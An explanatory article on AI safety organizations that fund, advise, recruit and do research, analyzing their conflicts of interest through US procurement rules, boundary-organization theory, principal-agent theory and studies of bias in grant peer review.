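# AI safety organizations that fund, advise, recruit and do research: conflicts of interest, benefits for knowledge, and safeguards

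## What these organizations are and which roles they combine

AI safety is a field of research and policy that aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. A large part of it is alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, including when the systems become more capable. AI companies and universities do some of this work, and a fairly small set of nonprofits, philanthropic funders and government institutes does much of the rest. Many of these organizations combine several roles, so the same one may award research grants, advise a ministry, train newcomers and run its own experiments.

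A grantmaker who also does research can often see what is wrong with a proposal, but the applicant may be a competitor, which creates a conflict of interest.

### The four functions

Funding means giving money or computing resources to others for AI safety work. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* is an update from Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The largest AI safety grant in the update is $160 million in 2026 for Resolution, a new research nonprofit.

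Advising means helping governments or companies make decisions about AI. In 2025, for example, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research and training nonprofit, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for the riskiest general-purpose AI systems, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

Recruiting means training researchers and helping them into jobs. GovAI also does this, through three-month fellowships. About 18,000 people applied in 2025, and GovAI took 81 (74 according to its director's note). Roughly 60% of its alumni hold a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship.

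Research means investigating AI safety questions in-house. Resolution, for instance, wants to prove asymptotic guarantees, which would show that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behavior to a tolerable level given enough training time and data. Such guarantees exist for some simpler learning algorithms but not for neural networks, so Resolution plans to prove them under certain assumptions about the training process. It also wants to bring alignment practice as close as possible to methods that the guarantees support, even if the assumptions do not strictly hold.

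A hybrid organization performs at least two of four functions in AI safety: funding, advising, recruiting and research. A full hybrid performs all four. Two organizations do not count as a hybrid just because they share a donor or employ the same researcher.

Some activities count only partly toward a function. One is regranting (making grants from money received as a grant) on a small budget. Another is hiring many safety researchers for one's own staff, which moves people and knowledge around the field but trains nobody for a job elsewhere. An organization that performs two functions only if these activities are counted is a partial hybrid.

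### Which organizations do what

The UK AI Security Institute, a research organization inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, comes closest to combining all four roles of funding, advising, recruiting and research. It says that it evaluates the risks of advanced AI, informs policymakers and works with developers. According to its *Grants* page, it offers up to £200,000 per project, and its researchers help shortlisted applicants. A larger fund, described on the institute's *The Alignment Project* page, awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. That fund's backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and the same page advertises jobs at the institute.

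The AI Security Institute fills the recruiting role only partly, because it hires for itself and not for the field at large. On its *Careers* page, it promises recruits an unusual benefit, access to several leading AI models before their release.

GovAI performs three functions in full. Its staff worked on the European code and also gave feedback on safety frameworks to frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models. In these frameworks, a company sets thresholds of unacceptable risk and describes how it will stay below them. GovAI's research is mostly about governance rather than alignment. It pays its fellows but lists no grant program among its activities. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, some fellows in summer 2026 worked on projects proposed by outside partners, including the UK institute and FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit.

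Resolution is mainly a research organization, but it announced that its grant includes money to regrant to outside alignment research and shared infrastructure. It wants 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and does not currently plan to take on people who still need substantial mentoring. That may change, since one cofounder's profile at MATS, a program that matches trainee researchers with mentors, lists "launching or revamping our grantmaking or Fellows program" as a possible project (*Alex Holness-Tofts (Resolution)*).

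Coefficient Giving is primarily a funder, but it also recruits. Through Project Tailwind, it tries to find people who could found ambitious AI safety organizations, especially among staff at frontier AI companies, and to fund what they start.

AI developers give grants too. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers outside researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's model-training service. The company lists research directions it finds promising, such as safeguards that survive when a user retrains an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). It releases such models itself, so it is funding research on a kind of product in which it has a stake. It also publishes its thinking on the safety of its own open models, which is research only in a loose sense.

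Lightcone Infrastructure is hard to classify. It runs the online forum LessWrong, the venue Lighthaven, and a platform where donors, applicants and paid evaluators meet. According to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, donors keep full control of their money and pay a 5% fee on each grant, with 3% going to Lightcone and 2% to the evaluators. Lightcone therefore shapes how funding decisions happen without making them. This role is better counted as partial funding than as no funding, but partial funding alone does not make an organization a hybrid.

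| Organization | Funding | Advising | Recruiting | Research | Type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Yes | Partial: hires for itself | Yes | Hybrid, nearly full |
| GovAI | – | Yes | Yes | Yes, on governance | Hybrid |
| Resolution | Partial: small regranting budget | – | Partial: hires for itself | Yes | Partial hybrid |
| Coefficient Giving | Yes | – | Partial: seeks out founders | – | Partial hybrid |
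| Thinking Machines Lab | Yes, in credits | – | – | Partial | Partial hybrid |
| Lightcone Infrastructure, through Lightcone Commons | Partial: matches donors and applicants | – | – | – | Not a hybrid |

A dash means that the organization's cited account of its work includes no such activity.

### Why the roles cluster

The field is young, so separate organizations for funding, advice, recruitment and research have had little time to form. GovAI is about ten years old, and the UK institute dates from 2023.

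Experienced people are also scarce, perhaps scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving, which expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, names staff time as the main limit on its impact. Resolution sees a shortage of experienced researchers who could join founding teams, and concedes that it may worsen the shortage by hiring them. The same people therefore take on one role after another. MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts* describes one such career. Holness-Tofts built a headhunting tool that has made more than 50 placements in AI safety and governance, then led strategy and operations for the UK institute's Alignment Project, then cofounded Resolution. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution's research, was previously the institute's chief scientist. People like these bring contacts and habits from their earlier jobs, which makes it natural for a new organization to take up some of the same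 work.

Funders are few as well. GovAI names three institutional donors for 2025, and Resolution is starting with Coefficient Giving as its only funder. A large funder that notices a gap in such a field cannot count on others to fill it. Coefficient Giving considers it part of its job to help create organizations it thinks should exist, so it looks for founders as well as making grants.

Finally, much of the research needs access to labs. Resolution expects AI companies to keep some of their best models from general release for long periods, and to share them only with outsiders who have invested heavily in security. One large organization can spread that cost over many projects. A body that already advises labs or belongs to a government can probably negotiate access more easily, though it then has a reason to avoid damaging that relationship.

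Organizations sometimes add a new role to remedy the side effects of an old one. Resolution worried that a large organization would have a fundraising advantage over small ones, and suggested regranting as one way to offset this. That is reasonable, but it means Resolution judges groups it competes with for staff.

### Personal and organizational conflicts

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest could improperly influence a judgment that someone owes to someone else. An honest person can have a conflict and still judge well, because the term describes the person's situation rather than their character.

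In a personal conflict, the secondary interest belongs to an individual, such as a grant officer who scores an application from her brother's laboratory or an adviser who holds shares in a company that his advice affects. An organizational conflict comes from the organization's several roles, and it exists even if no employee has a private stake. One way to tell the two apart is to imagine replacing every employee with a stranger who has no friends, shares or history in the field. This would remove the grant officer's conflict, but not the conflict of an organization whose research program competes with its applicants.

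An officer with a personal conflict of interest can hand the case to a colleague, but this doesn't remedy an organizational conflict, because the colleague works for the same employer and so has the same conflict.

US procurement law treats personal and organizational conflicts of interest separately. The rules on personal conflicts are in part 3 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation and apply to individuals. For example, a contractor must obtain a signed nondisclosure agreement from each covered employee, according to *FAR Council Finalizes Revisions to Parts 3, 17, 27 and 45*, a summary by the law firm Schwabe. The rules on organizational conflicts are in their own subpart.

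### Three kinds of organizational conflict

Government agencies often pay a contractor for advice on what to buy, and the same contractor may then want to sell them what it recommended. US procurement officials have dealt with this conflict for decades, and their vocabulary also works well for AI safety. Their rules mostly do not apply, because they govern federal purchases, including those from nonprofits, but not a private foundation's grants.

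The current rules are in subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, *Organizational and Consultant Conflicts of Interest* (2026). Section 9.505 states two principles: preventing conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgment, and preventing unfair competitive advantage. Lawyers usually divide conflicts into biased ground rules, impaired objectivity and unequal access to information. These three terms do not appear in the subpart. They come from case law, and Congress adopted them in a 2022 act that ordered an update of the regulation.

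The proposed rule *Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition* (Federal Register, 2025) would define all three and move the subject to a new subpart 3.12. It would also match the three names to the two principles by treating biased ground rules and unequal access as the two sources of unfair advantage. The final rule was due in June 2024, but in July 2026 four senators complained that there was still none (Peters, Grassley and colleagues, 2026). The *FAR Overhaul*, a separate rewrite of the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation, leaves organizational conflicts in subpart 9.5 with the same section numbers.

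Biased ground rules arise when a body's work on one contract lets it influence the requirements or selection criteria for another that it might win. In one of the regulation's examples, a company designs a training curriculum for an agency, which then includes it in a request for proposals. The company may not bid to do the training. A similar conflict could arise if a government asked a safety institute to specify the tests a model must pass before release, and later invited bids to run them. If the institute had written its own method into the specification, it would have an advantage over other bidders. The proposed definition covers skewing a competition "whether intentionally or not", so the institute's intent would not matter.

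A body has impaired objectivity when its other interests give it a reason to be less than impartial. The proposed rule gives the example of a contractor that helps an agency implement a regulation while also helping industry comply with it. GovAI was in a broadly similar position in 2025, since one of its researchers helped lead the drafting of the European code while its staff advised frontier labs on their safety frameworks. This overlap is not evidence of biased advice. It is also a reason to include such a person in the drafting, because people who have worked through the companies' frameworks are likely to know which requirements would make a difference.

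Unequal access to information is the advantage an organization gets from seeing information that its competitors cannot. In the regulation's example, a company studies the use of lasers in communications for an agency and receives confidential information from other firms as part of the work. The company must agree to protect that information and may not use it to sell lasers to the government. Similarly, if an AI safety funder has its own laboratory, its staff could read an unpublished proposal, and its researchers, knowing that the idea looks promising, could get the result before the applicant does.

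Some advantages of this sort are fair. A firm that developed a system usually knows more about producing it than its rivals do, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation calls this advantage unavoidable and lets the firm compete. The proposed rule makes a similar allowance for expertise that a contractor gained on earlier work. The same distinction applies to hybrids in AI safety, where much of the benefit comes from staff using their own experience and much of the harm from their using applicants' unpublished work. For example, a grantmaker who has run similar experiments can spot a flaw in a proposed one, but she could also pass an applicant's unpublished design to her own team. In practice the two uses can be hard to separate, because grantmakers can't simply forget the good proposals they have read.

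### The six pairs

Conflicts arise between pairs of functions, so they increase faster than the number of functions. An organization with two functions has one pair, one with three has three pairs, and one with all four has six. The grid shows the main conflict in each pair, though most pairs have more than one.

| Pair of functions | Main conflict | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Funding and advising | The body recommends policies that favor the projects it has paid for | Impaired objectivity |
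| Funding and recruiting | The body favors its own trainees, or people it hopes to hire, when it awards grants | Impaired objectivity |
| Funding and research | The body judges its competitors' proposals and reads their unpublished ideas | Impaired objectivity; unequal access to information |
| Advising and recruiting | The body softens its advice to offices and labs where it wants to place people | Impaired objectivity |
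| Advising and research | The body recommends standards or tests that favor its own methods | Biased ground rules |
| Recruiting and research | The body steers trainees toward its own research agenda and vacancies, whatever suits them best | Impaired objectivity |

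## What the theory of boundary organizations requires of them

Each of these conflicts arises because one organization serves several groups that want different things from it. Scholars of science policy call organizations in that position boundary organizations. A boundary organization works between science and another domain, usually government, and answers to both. The theory of these organizations took shape around 2000, and most of its cases come from health, farming and climate policy. It suits AI safety because it explains what an organization needs if people on both sides are to rely on it, and does not treat mixed roles as a defect in themselves.

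### How scientists draw the line around science

Philosophers have long looked for a feature that separates science from other activities. Karl Popper proposed that a theory is scientific only if evidence could refute it. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983), the sociologist Thomas Gieryn studied how scientists draw the line in practice, when money and authority depend on it. In what he calls boundary-work, scientists set science apart from a rival activity in the eyes of the public by pointing to selected characteristics of science, such as its methods or values.

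John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London, described science in two rather inconsistent ways. He called it practical and based on observed facts when arguing against the clergy, but theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when arguing against engineers, whose steam engines and telegraphs seemed to owe little to research. Gieryn does not think this was dishonest, because science has both sides. Tyndall chose whichever one helped the case for public support.

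Tyndall also advised the Board of Trade on lighting Britain's lighthouses, from 1866 until he resigned in protest in 1882. He thought good policy required more fundamental research, but the engineers, who were content to decide with the knowledge they had, won the argument. Tyndall may have been right, but he was a researcher recommending research, so the Board would have found it hard to separate his expertise from his interest.

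Scientists also use boundary-work to keep out rivals who claim to be scientists. In early 19th-century Edinburgh, anatomists did this to phrenologists, who claimed to read a person's character from bumps on the skull. The critics had good arguments. When experiments by the philosopher William Hamilton contradicted a phrenological claim about the size of the cerebellum in men and women, the leading phrenologist, George Combe, replied that phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an exact one. But the anatomists also stood to lose reputation and opportunities if phrenology succeeded, and Combe complained that experts who had already expressed contempt for it could not judge it fairly. Edinburgh University refused to appoint him to its chair of logic.

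A funder with its own alignment program is in a similar position to the anatomists when it decides which proposals count as alignment research. It may know more about the question than anyone else, and it also has a stake in the answer. The anatomists were right, but an outsider can't tell from such a verdict alone whether it came from knowledge or self-interest.

The evidence for keeping science and policy strictly apart is not encouraging. In *Between Politics and Science* (2000), David Guston, the political scientist who developed the idea of boundary organizations, cites Sheila Jasanoff's study of the scientific advisory committees of US regulators. By his account, she found that policy making became harder when scientists and officials insisted on a clean separation, and easier when they deliberately blurred the line. Her cases give no rule for how much blurring is right, and Guston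 also sees risks in too much of it. In *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (2001), he describes the "politicization of science" and the "scientification of politics", in which one side unthinkingly copies the other's norms. Science would be politicized, for example, if a research team started to choose its experiments by how ministers would receive the results.

### Objects that both sides can use

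People can work together across such a line without agreeing on what the work is for. *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (Star and Griesemer, 1989) showed this in a history of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley, California. Its founder, Annie Alexander, was an heir to a shipping and sugar fortune and a keen amateur naturalist. She funded the museum, recruited its first director, Joseph Grinnell, and helped with the research, contributing over 20,000 specimens herself.

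Grinnell wanted to study how the environment shapes evolution and needed specimens from amateur collectors and hired field hands, who had their own reasons for taking part. Star and Griesemer explain the museum's success partly by Grinnell's precise rules for collecting and recording specimens, which made material from very different people comparable. Their other explanation is that the participants shared "boundary objects", which each group can use in its own way but which stay recognizably the same. The four types they distinguish are repositories (such as a museum collection), ideal types (simplified descriptions), coincident boundaries (the same area, mapped for different purposes) and standardized forms.

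A test for dangerous capabilities in an AI model could work the same way. The developer might use the result to decide whether to release the model, a ministry might use it to judge whether it needs a new rule, and an academic might use it as data.

Boundary objects hold a collaboration together only as long as everyone consents to use them, so the test stops working as one if the ministry stops trusting it. Guston therefore looked for something more durable. Standardized packages, a term from the sociologist Joan Fujimura, are a more durable form that combines boundary objects with common methods, which change how people on each side work. Guston then went further, to an organization whose job is to produce boundary objects and standardized packages and keep both sides using them.

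### Guston's three criteria

Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, list three criteria for a boundary organization:

- It provides the opportunity, and sometimes the incentives, for people to create and use boundary objects and standardized packages.
- It involves people from both sides of the boundary, along with professionals who often mediate between them.
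- It exists at the frontier between science and politics, with a distinct line of accountability to each.

In the same publication, David Cash gives a good example of all three in the county extension agents who bring agricultural research to farmers on the High Plains of the United States. He interviewed more than 80 scientists, managers, extension agents and farmers, and surveyed 220 county agents, to study how the region manages a shrinking aquifer. The agents help produce computer models of crops and groundwater, which need farmers' data to be realistic and scientists' methods to be sound. They also take farmers' questions to researchers and turn general findings into advice for particular sites.

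An elected county committee helps set each educator's priorities and can recommend hiring or firing to the educator's employer, the state agricultural college. This makes educators accountable to both farmers and scientists, because they risk losing their jobs if they ignore either group.

Cash concluded that the case supports the theory. The support is fairly weak, because the workshop looked at only five organizations, picked as likely candidates, and Guston describes the workshop as a "plausibility probe" rather than a formal test.

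### Principals, agents and the patent office at the NIH

The accountability criterion comes from principal-agent theory, which economists developed to analyze delegation. A principal delegates a task it cannot do to an agent, who knows more than the principal about how well the task was done. In science policy, the principal is usually a government and the agents are researchers.

Two problems follow, both with names from insurance. In adverse selection, the principal picks the wrong agent because it can't judge the candidates. For example, the people most eager to buy health insurance are often the most likely to fall ill. In moral hazard, the agent behaves badly after the deal, as when the owner of an insured building burns it down. A funder faces adverse selection when it can't tell a strong research team from a weak one, and moral hazard when the team it has chosen shirks or drifts. A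 team can drift for reasons other than laziness. Guston mentions "bootstrapping", a traditional practice in which researchers hold back money meant for one project to explore another. This may be good for science, but the funder didn't agree to it.

The usual remedies are monitoring and incentives, and competition among agents can also help. Trust alone tends not to last. Braun and Guston (2003), in *Principal–agent theory and research policy*, describe a game by the science policy scholar van der Meulen in which the funder can trust or monitor and the researcher can comply or not. If the funder trusts, the researcher gains by slacking, and the funder then gains by monitoring. A monitored researcher does better to comply, but once researchers comply, the funder can save the cost of monitoring by going back to trust, so no pair of choices is stable.

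Cooperation can become stable if the two sides expect to deal with each other for a long time. According to Van der Meulen, an intermediary funding agency, peer review, agreement on policy goals, and competition among researchers all help. Competition is likely to be weak in AI safety whenever only a handful of teams can do a piece of work.

For three decades after the Second World War, the US government mostly trusted that scientists would police their own conduct and that basic research would turn into useful products by itself, according to Guston's essay *Retiring the Social Contract for Science* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2000). Both assumptions came into doubt in the late 1970s, the first because of misconduct cases and the second because Congress suspected that publicly funded research was doing too little for American industry. Laws passed in 1980 and 1986 gave research institutions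 and their scientists rights to inventions that the government had paid for.

The Office of Technology Transfer at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US agency for medical research, put this into practice. Its lawyers and licensing specialists helped the agency's scientists patent their inventions and find companies to use them. Patents made good boundary objects because a scientist could use one to establish priority for a discovery and perhaps earn royalties, and a politician could point to the same patent as a sign that research money was well spent. The office also produced a standardized package, a model research agreement that new projects with companies could start from. It developed this over time, after a working group had at first negotiated each agreement separately.

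In principal-agent terms, the royalties were an incentive and the patent counts were a form of monitoring, both meant to reduce moral hazard. Guston (1999), in *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science*, concludes that the office kept the boundary stable by being a successful agent for both politicians and scientists.

In this case, evaluators came to judge research partly by patents, licenses and royalties, which are easy to count. But productive research also includes work on public missions, and innovations that have no market price, as the essay in Issues in Science and Technology points out. An office like this one could satisfy both its principals while neglecting such research.

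### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Scholars of boundary work have criteria for the advice an organization produces, as well as for its accountability. *Toward a General Theory of Boundary Work* (Clark, Tomich and colleagues, 2010) uses three, building on earlier research by Cash and others. Advice is credible if it handles evidence in a technically adequate way, salient if it is relevant to the decision, and legitimate if it is fair, unbiased and respectful of the people affected. Technical information is more likely to influence policy when several groups with a stake in the decision perceive it as having all three qualities. Even a sound report has little influence on people who think its writers ignored them.

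Improving one of the three qualities can weaken another. Months of outside review make an evaluation of an AI model more credible, but the company may release the model before the review ends. Working closely with a lab makes advice more salient, because the advisers learn which measures are practical, but critics of the lab may doubt that the advice is impartial. Consulting everyone affected improves legitimacy but takes time. The Health Effects Institute, which the US government and car makers jointly fund to study air pollution, faced one of these trade-offs. A 1993 review by the National Academy of Sciences found the institute's research high in quality but lacking in relevance and timeliness.

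Sometimes one improvement serves several qualities at once. The International Research Institute for Climate Prediction produces seasonal forecasts of rain and temperature, and farmers asked it for forecasts covering smaller areas. Guston and colleagues note that finer models would please both the farmers, who could apply the forecasts more easily, and climate scientists, who would consider the models technically better.

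The right balance of credibility, salience and legitimacy also depends on how people will use the information. According to Clark and colleagues, credibility is the main challenge when researchers use findings only to advance general understanding. Salience presumably matters more when a single official has to decide, and legitimacy when several parties are bargaining with each other. An organization that publishes alignment research and also advises on a contested regulation therefore has to meet two standards, and a good record on one is little evidence of how well it meets the other.

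### Miller's hybrid management

Clark Miller, a scholar of science and politics, examines what the same organizations produce. Miller (2006), in *Boundary Organizations*, uses "hybrid" for things that mix technical and political elements. (AI safety organizations are hybrids in a different sense.) Miller's example is the rules for counting a country's greenhouse gas emissions. How much methane a cow produces is a scientific question, but the decision at one point to count cows and leave out deer was a judgment about responsibility, based on the argument that countries are responsible for farming but not for wild animals.

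Miller divides the management of such products into four tasks. Hybridization combines the technical and political parts into something people can use. Deconstruction takes the product apart to show which assumptions and values went into it. Boundary work settles which questions count as scientific and which as political. Cross-jurisdictional coordination sends each question to a body with the authority to answer it. When work on the emissions rules stalled, the advisory body to the UN climate convention separated the scientific and policy elements of the disputed point and asked the appropriate bodies for clarification.

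The thresholds in a frontier lab's safety framework are hybrids in Miller's sense. Researchers can measure how much a model helps a novice carry out a cyberattack, but how much help is too much depends on how people weigh the harm against the model's benefits. If one organization both measures this help and recommends the threshold, readers may mistake the recommendation for a technical finding. The remedy is deconstruction, which is fairly easy because the organization only has to state the measurement and the value judgment separately.

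### Objections to the theory

Miller finds the picture of an organization between science and politics too narrow. The picture came from US politics, where people insist on separating the two more than they do in international bodies. Miller prefers to think of the boundary as a borderland rather than a fine line. Many organizations also serve more than two groups. The climate prediction institute, for example, answers to forecasters and to farmers, fisheries and dam managers in several countries, all with different needs.

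Guston co-wrote the 2010 paper with Clark and colleagues, which amounts to a reply. They studied international agricultural research and distinguished six kinds of boundary work, according to whether the knowledge comes from one source or several, and whether it serves general understanding, one person's decision or a negotiation. Each kind needs its own way of organizing participation and accountability. This answers the objection but complicates the theory by replacing "both sides" with "every group with a stake".

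An organization that serves more groups also faces more conflicting demands. A lab may share an unreleased model with it on condition that the results stay secret, while its role as a government adviser obliges it to report them. Braun and Guston observe that an agent with several principals is in a better position than an agent with one. The extra freedom can protect an organization from capture by a single patron, but it can also let the organization play its patrons off against each other. A well-designed product can reconcile some demands, as finer forecasts would, and sending the political questions elsewhere can remove others. Neither helps much when the dispute is about secrecy, and the organization may then have to turn down one of the roles.

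The most important objection for AI safety is to Guston's criterion of success, which is that a boundary organization pleases two sets of principals and remains stable. An organization could meet this criterion by never telling either set anything unwelcome. Closure is also an unreliable sign of failure. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions, earned a reputation for neutrality because it had to satisfy both Democrats and Republicans, but the new Republican Congress closed it in 1995, mainly to show fiscal discipline.

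A partial defense is that an organization that has been stable for a long time has probably kept some balance. According to Braun and Guston, scientists and politicians have each captured research funding agencies in some periods, and capture by either side eventually destabilizes the arrangement. Miller prefers to look at results in society, such as whether the policy problem is shrinking, but admits that so many other things affect the problem that cause and effect are hard to establish. This is even harder in AI safety, where the most serious harms may lie in the future. Donors and governments have to go by papers, test results and job placements, which show that an organization is busy and competent but not that it has made AI safer.

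### The principals of an alignment hybrid

An organization that funds, advises, recruits and does alignment research has at least five principals. These principals differ a good deal in what they can do if the organization serves them badly.

| Principal | What it wants from the organization | What it can withhold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Donors | Good grants and good research for the money | Money |
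| Governments | Sound advice in time for decisions | Money, official status |
| Frontier labs | Usable safety methods, discreet evaluations | Access to models, sometimes money |
| Researchers | Fair grant decisions, jobs, results to build on | Applications, peer reviews, cooperation |
| The public | A lower risk of serious harm | Very little, except through governments |

The public has the largest stake in these organizations' work but the least leverage over them. The labs have the most unusual position, because they are principals of organizations that also examine them. For instance, the UK AI Security Institute evaluates advanced models, while AI companies help fund its Alignment Project. The county educator's dual accountability works because farmers and scientists can both punish the educator for neglecting them. Dual accountability would work less well here if the labs could punish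 an organization for being honest.

Combining funding with research creates a deeper problem. A donor who can't judge alignment research hires an expert grantmaker to judge it. The grantmaker is the donor's agent, but it is also a principal to the researchers it funds, because it picks teams and checks their progress. This arrangement reduces both adverse selection and moral hazard, since the grantmaker knows much more than the donor.

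If the grantmaker spends part of the money on its own research team, it is both principal and agent for that team. It chose the team, sets the goals and reports on the results. The donor hired an expert because it couldn't judge such results itself, and it still can't. The knowledge that made the grantmaker a good monitor of others also makes its own work hard to monitor, so there may be nobody outside checking it.

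When a team publishes a paper, other researchers can find errors in it, but they can't see the experiments the team abandoned or know whether a rejected applicant would have done better with the same money. To judge the second, someone outside the organization has to compare the in-house work with the proposals it displaced. The NIH, which funds outside scientists and also runs its own laboratories, separates its review staff from other functions. This gives some protection, but the reviewing staff and the in-house scientists still have the same employer.

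### Five tests

The theory yields five yes-or-no questions for any hybrid organization in AI safety.

1. The use test: do at least two of its principals use its products for their own purposes?
2. The participation test: do people from the groups it affects help to set its agenda, with staff whose job is to mediate among them?
3. The accountability test: can at least two principals, each without the other's consent, impose a real cost on it for serving them badly?
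4. The outside-check test: for every function it performs, does someone competent and independent examine the work?
5. The open-assumptions test: can an outsider tell which parts of its advice are findings and which are value judgments?

The use test comes from Star and Griesemer and is also a rough measure of salience. Participation and accountability are Guston's criteria, extended to more than two sides, and mainly concern legitimacy. The outside check follows from principal-agent theory and protects credibility. The last test rephrases Miller's deconstruction as a question.

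An organization that both funds and does research will probably find the outside check the hardest to pass. Resolution, for example, would pass only if its sole funder, Coefficient Giving, or reviewers independent of Resolution could assess both its grants and its experiments. Coefficient Giving is short of staff time, so it may well need to pay outsiders to assess them.

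## How inside knowledge improves and biases the choice of grants

The best-informed grantmakers usually have friends, rivals and favorite ideas in the field. Whether their knowledge does more good than their favoritism does harm is partly an empirical question. The best evidence comes from medical and energy research, where economists have compared reviewers' scores with how close the reviewers were to the applicant or with the later results.

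### What each function learns from the others

A grantmaker who has spent months training a model to conceal a goal knows how such experiments tend to fail and can tell whether an applicant's timetable is realistic. Reading applications also helps grantmakers who do research, because many applications describe work that will not be published for a year or more. After reading dozens, they can see which methods are becoming more common and which problems no applicant has proposed to work on.

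A funder that also advises officials learns which questions matter. For example, an official who asks how to check a lab's claims about its safeguards may have found a good research problem. A funder that recruits can also better judge who is able, since a three-month fellowship reveals more about how a person works than a CV and two references.

Hazell worked on AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving for two and a half years. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), Hazell guesses that a third of that time went to things other than grants, including advising grantees on strategy, suggesting people they could hire, introducing possible collaborators and writing memos on what the field needed. To find founders for new projects, grantmakers also need a view of who does the best work and what nobody is covering. They form this view largely by talking to researchers, founders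 and policy experts.

Inside knowledge is most useful when an applicant has no track record. In 2019, Coefficient Giving made a first grant of $250,000 to what became MATS, the mentoring program for researchers. It was then a side project of some students, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows. This example is evidence that insiders can spot such a project early, but not of how often they do, because the funder chose it.

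The prospect of funding also distorts what insiders hear. Hazell notes that people behave differently toward someone who can fund them, though outright deception was rarer than expected. By Hazell's rough estimate, only the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people investigate AI safety grants worldwide, so an applicant whom one of them misjudges has few others to turn to.

### Closeness and quality at the NIH

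The NIH chooses most of its grants by peer review. Committees of working scientists score the applications, and each institute then funds them almost strictly in order of score until its budget runs out. Li (2013), in *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, used this system to separate the effects of reviewers' knowledge from those of their bias. She studied 93,558 applications from 1992 to 2005 for the agency's main research grant, and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years.

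To compare good and bad decisions, Li needed to know the quality of rejected applications as well as funded ones. Applicants for this grant often propose research that is nearly complete, and they tend to publish it even if the NIH turns them down. She matched application titles to papers by the same scientist on the same topic, and counted those papers' citations. She used only papers published within a year of the review, because the grant could hardly have paid for them.

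The effect of closeness was harder to isolate, because better scientists get more citations from everyone, including reviewers. Li solved this by using the fact that permanent committee members have more influence than temporary ones. Permanent members serve four-year terms and typically assess eight to ten applications per meeting, while temporary members assess one or two. The two groups have similar publication records, and many people serve in both roles at different times. Li compared applicants at the same meeting who had the same total number of close reviewers but different numbers of close permanent reviewers.

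Each additional permanent committee member who was close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4%. About 0.5 points of this was bias, meaning that it helped strong and weak applications alike. That is as much as an applicant would gain by improving the application by a quarter of a standard deviation. But committees also responded over 50% more strongly to quality when a permanent member was close to the applicant. A close reviewer could therefore hurt a weak applicant's chances, because that reviewer was better able to see the application's weaknesses.

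Li then simulated what the NIH would have funded if committees had treated these applicants like any others. About 2,500 decisions changed, and the new set of grants produced 2–3% fewer citations and publications. Expertise thus improved the choice of grants slightly more than bias worsened it. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2017), the published version, concludes that expertise "weakly" dominates bias.

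This result is modest, and I would not expect the same balance between knowledge and bias everywhere. The NIH bars an applicant's coauthors, advisers and colleagues from the discussion and the vote, so the study measures the effect of shared intellectual interests, not of friendship. AI safety is a much smaller field, where a grantmaker may well have worked with the applicant, so both the knowledge and the bias could be larger. Citations are also an imperfect measure, because if a whole field overrates a fashionable topic, reviewers who overrate it too will look like good judges.

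The differences between committees were larger than the effect of closeness. A one-standard-deviation improvement in an application's quality raised its chance of funding by about 6.3% at the median committee and 13.3% at the 75th percentile. Without the influence of close reviewers, the median effect fell to 4.7%. In the worst quarter to third of committees, better applications were less likely to get funded, perhaps because those committees had other goals, such as supporting new investigators. Choosing good reviewers therefore seems to matter more than choosing distant ones.

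Li also gives a theoretical reason to limit bias even when expertise outweighs it. In her model, a reviewer gets a private benefit when a related project is funded, and sets a bar for recommending it that is lower than the committee's by the size of that benefit. As long as the benefit is small, the committee does best to follow the reviewer's advice, even though this funds a few undeserving projects. Once the benefit passes a certain size, the committee does better to ignore the reviewer, and so loses the reviewer's knowledge.

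### When experts are harsher on their own field

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) found the opposite bias in a randomized study, *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*. They worked with a US medical school that was inviting short proposals for research on endocrine disease. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers, from inside and outside the field, and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals. The evaluators worked alone and did not know who had written the proposals.

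In a study by Boudreau and colleagues, evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. The closest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower on a ten-point scale than the most distant ones did, a large difference given that the standard deviation of all scores was 2.6. Boudreau and colleagues calculate that using only the closest experts would have moved the average proposal more than 30 places in the ranking. Reviewers of journal papers may behave similarly. Krisch's *Tough Crowd* describes a study in PLOS ONE in which the harshest critiques often came from the reviewers who knew the field best.

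Boudreau and colleagues think the likelier explanation is that experts notice more flaws, though rivalry could also explain the result. Any scientist can usually see a proposal's promise, but it is mainly specialists who notice problems with its method. If evaluators had been protecting their own work, they should also have marked down conventional proposals, which are close to existing research. Instead, the most novel fifth of proposals lost points. The result on novelty is less certain than the one on distance, because nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal, and very novel ideas may be worse on average.

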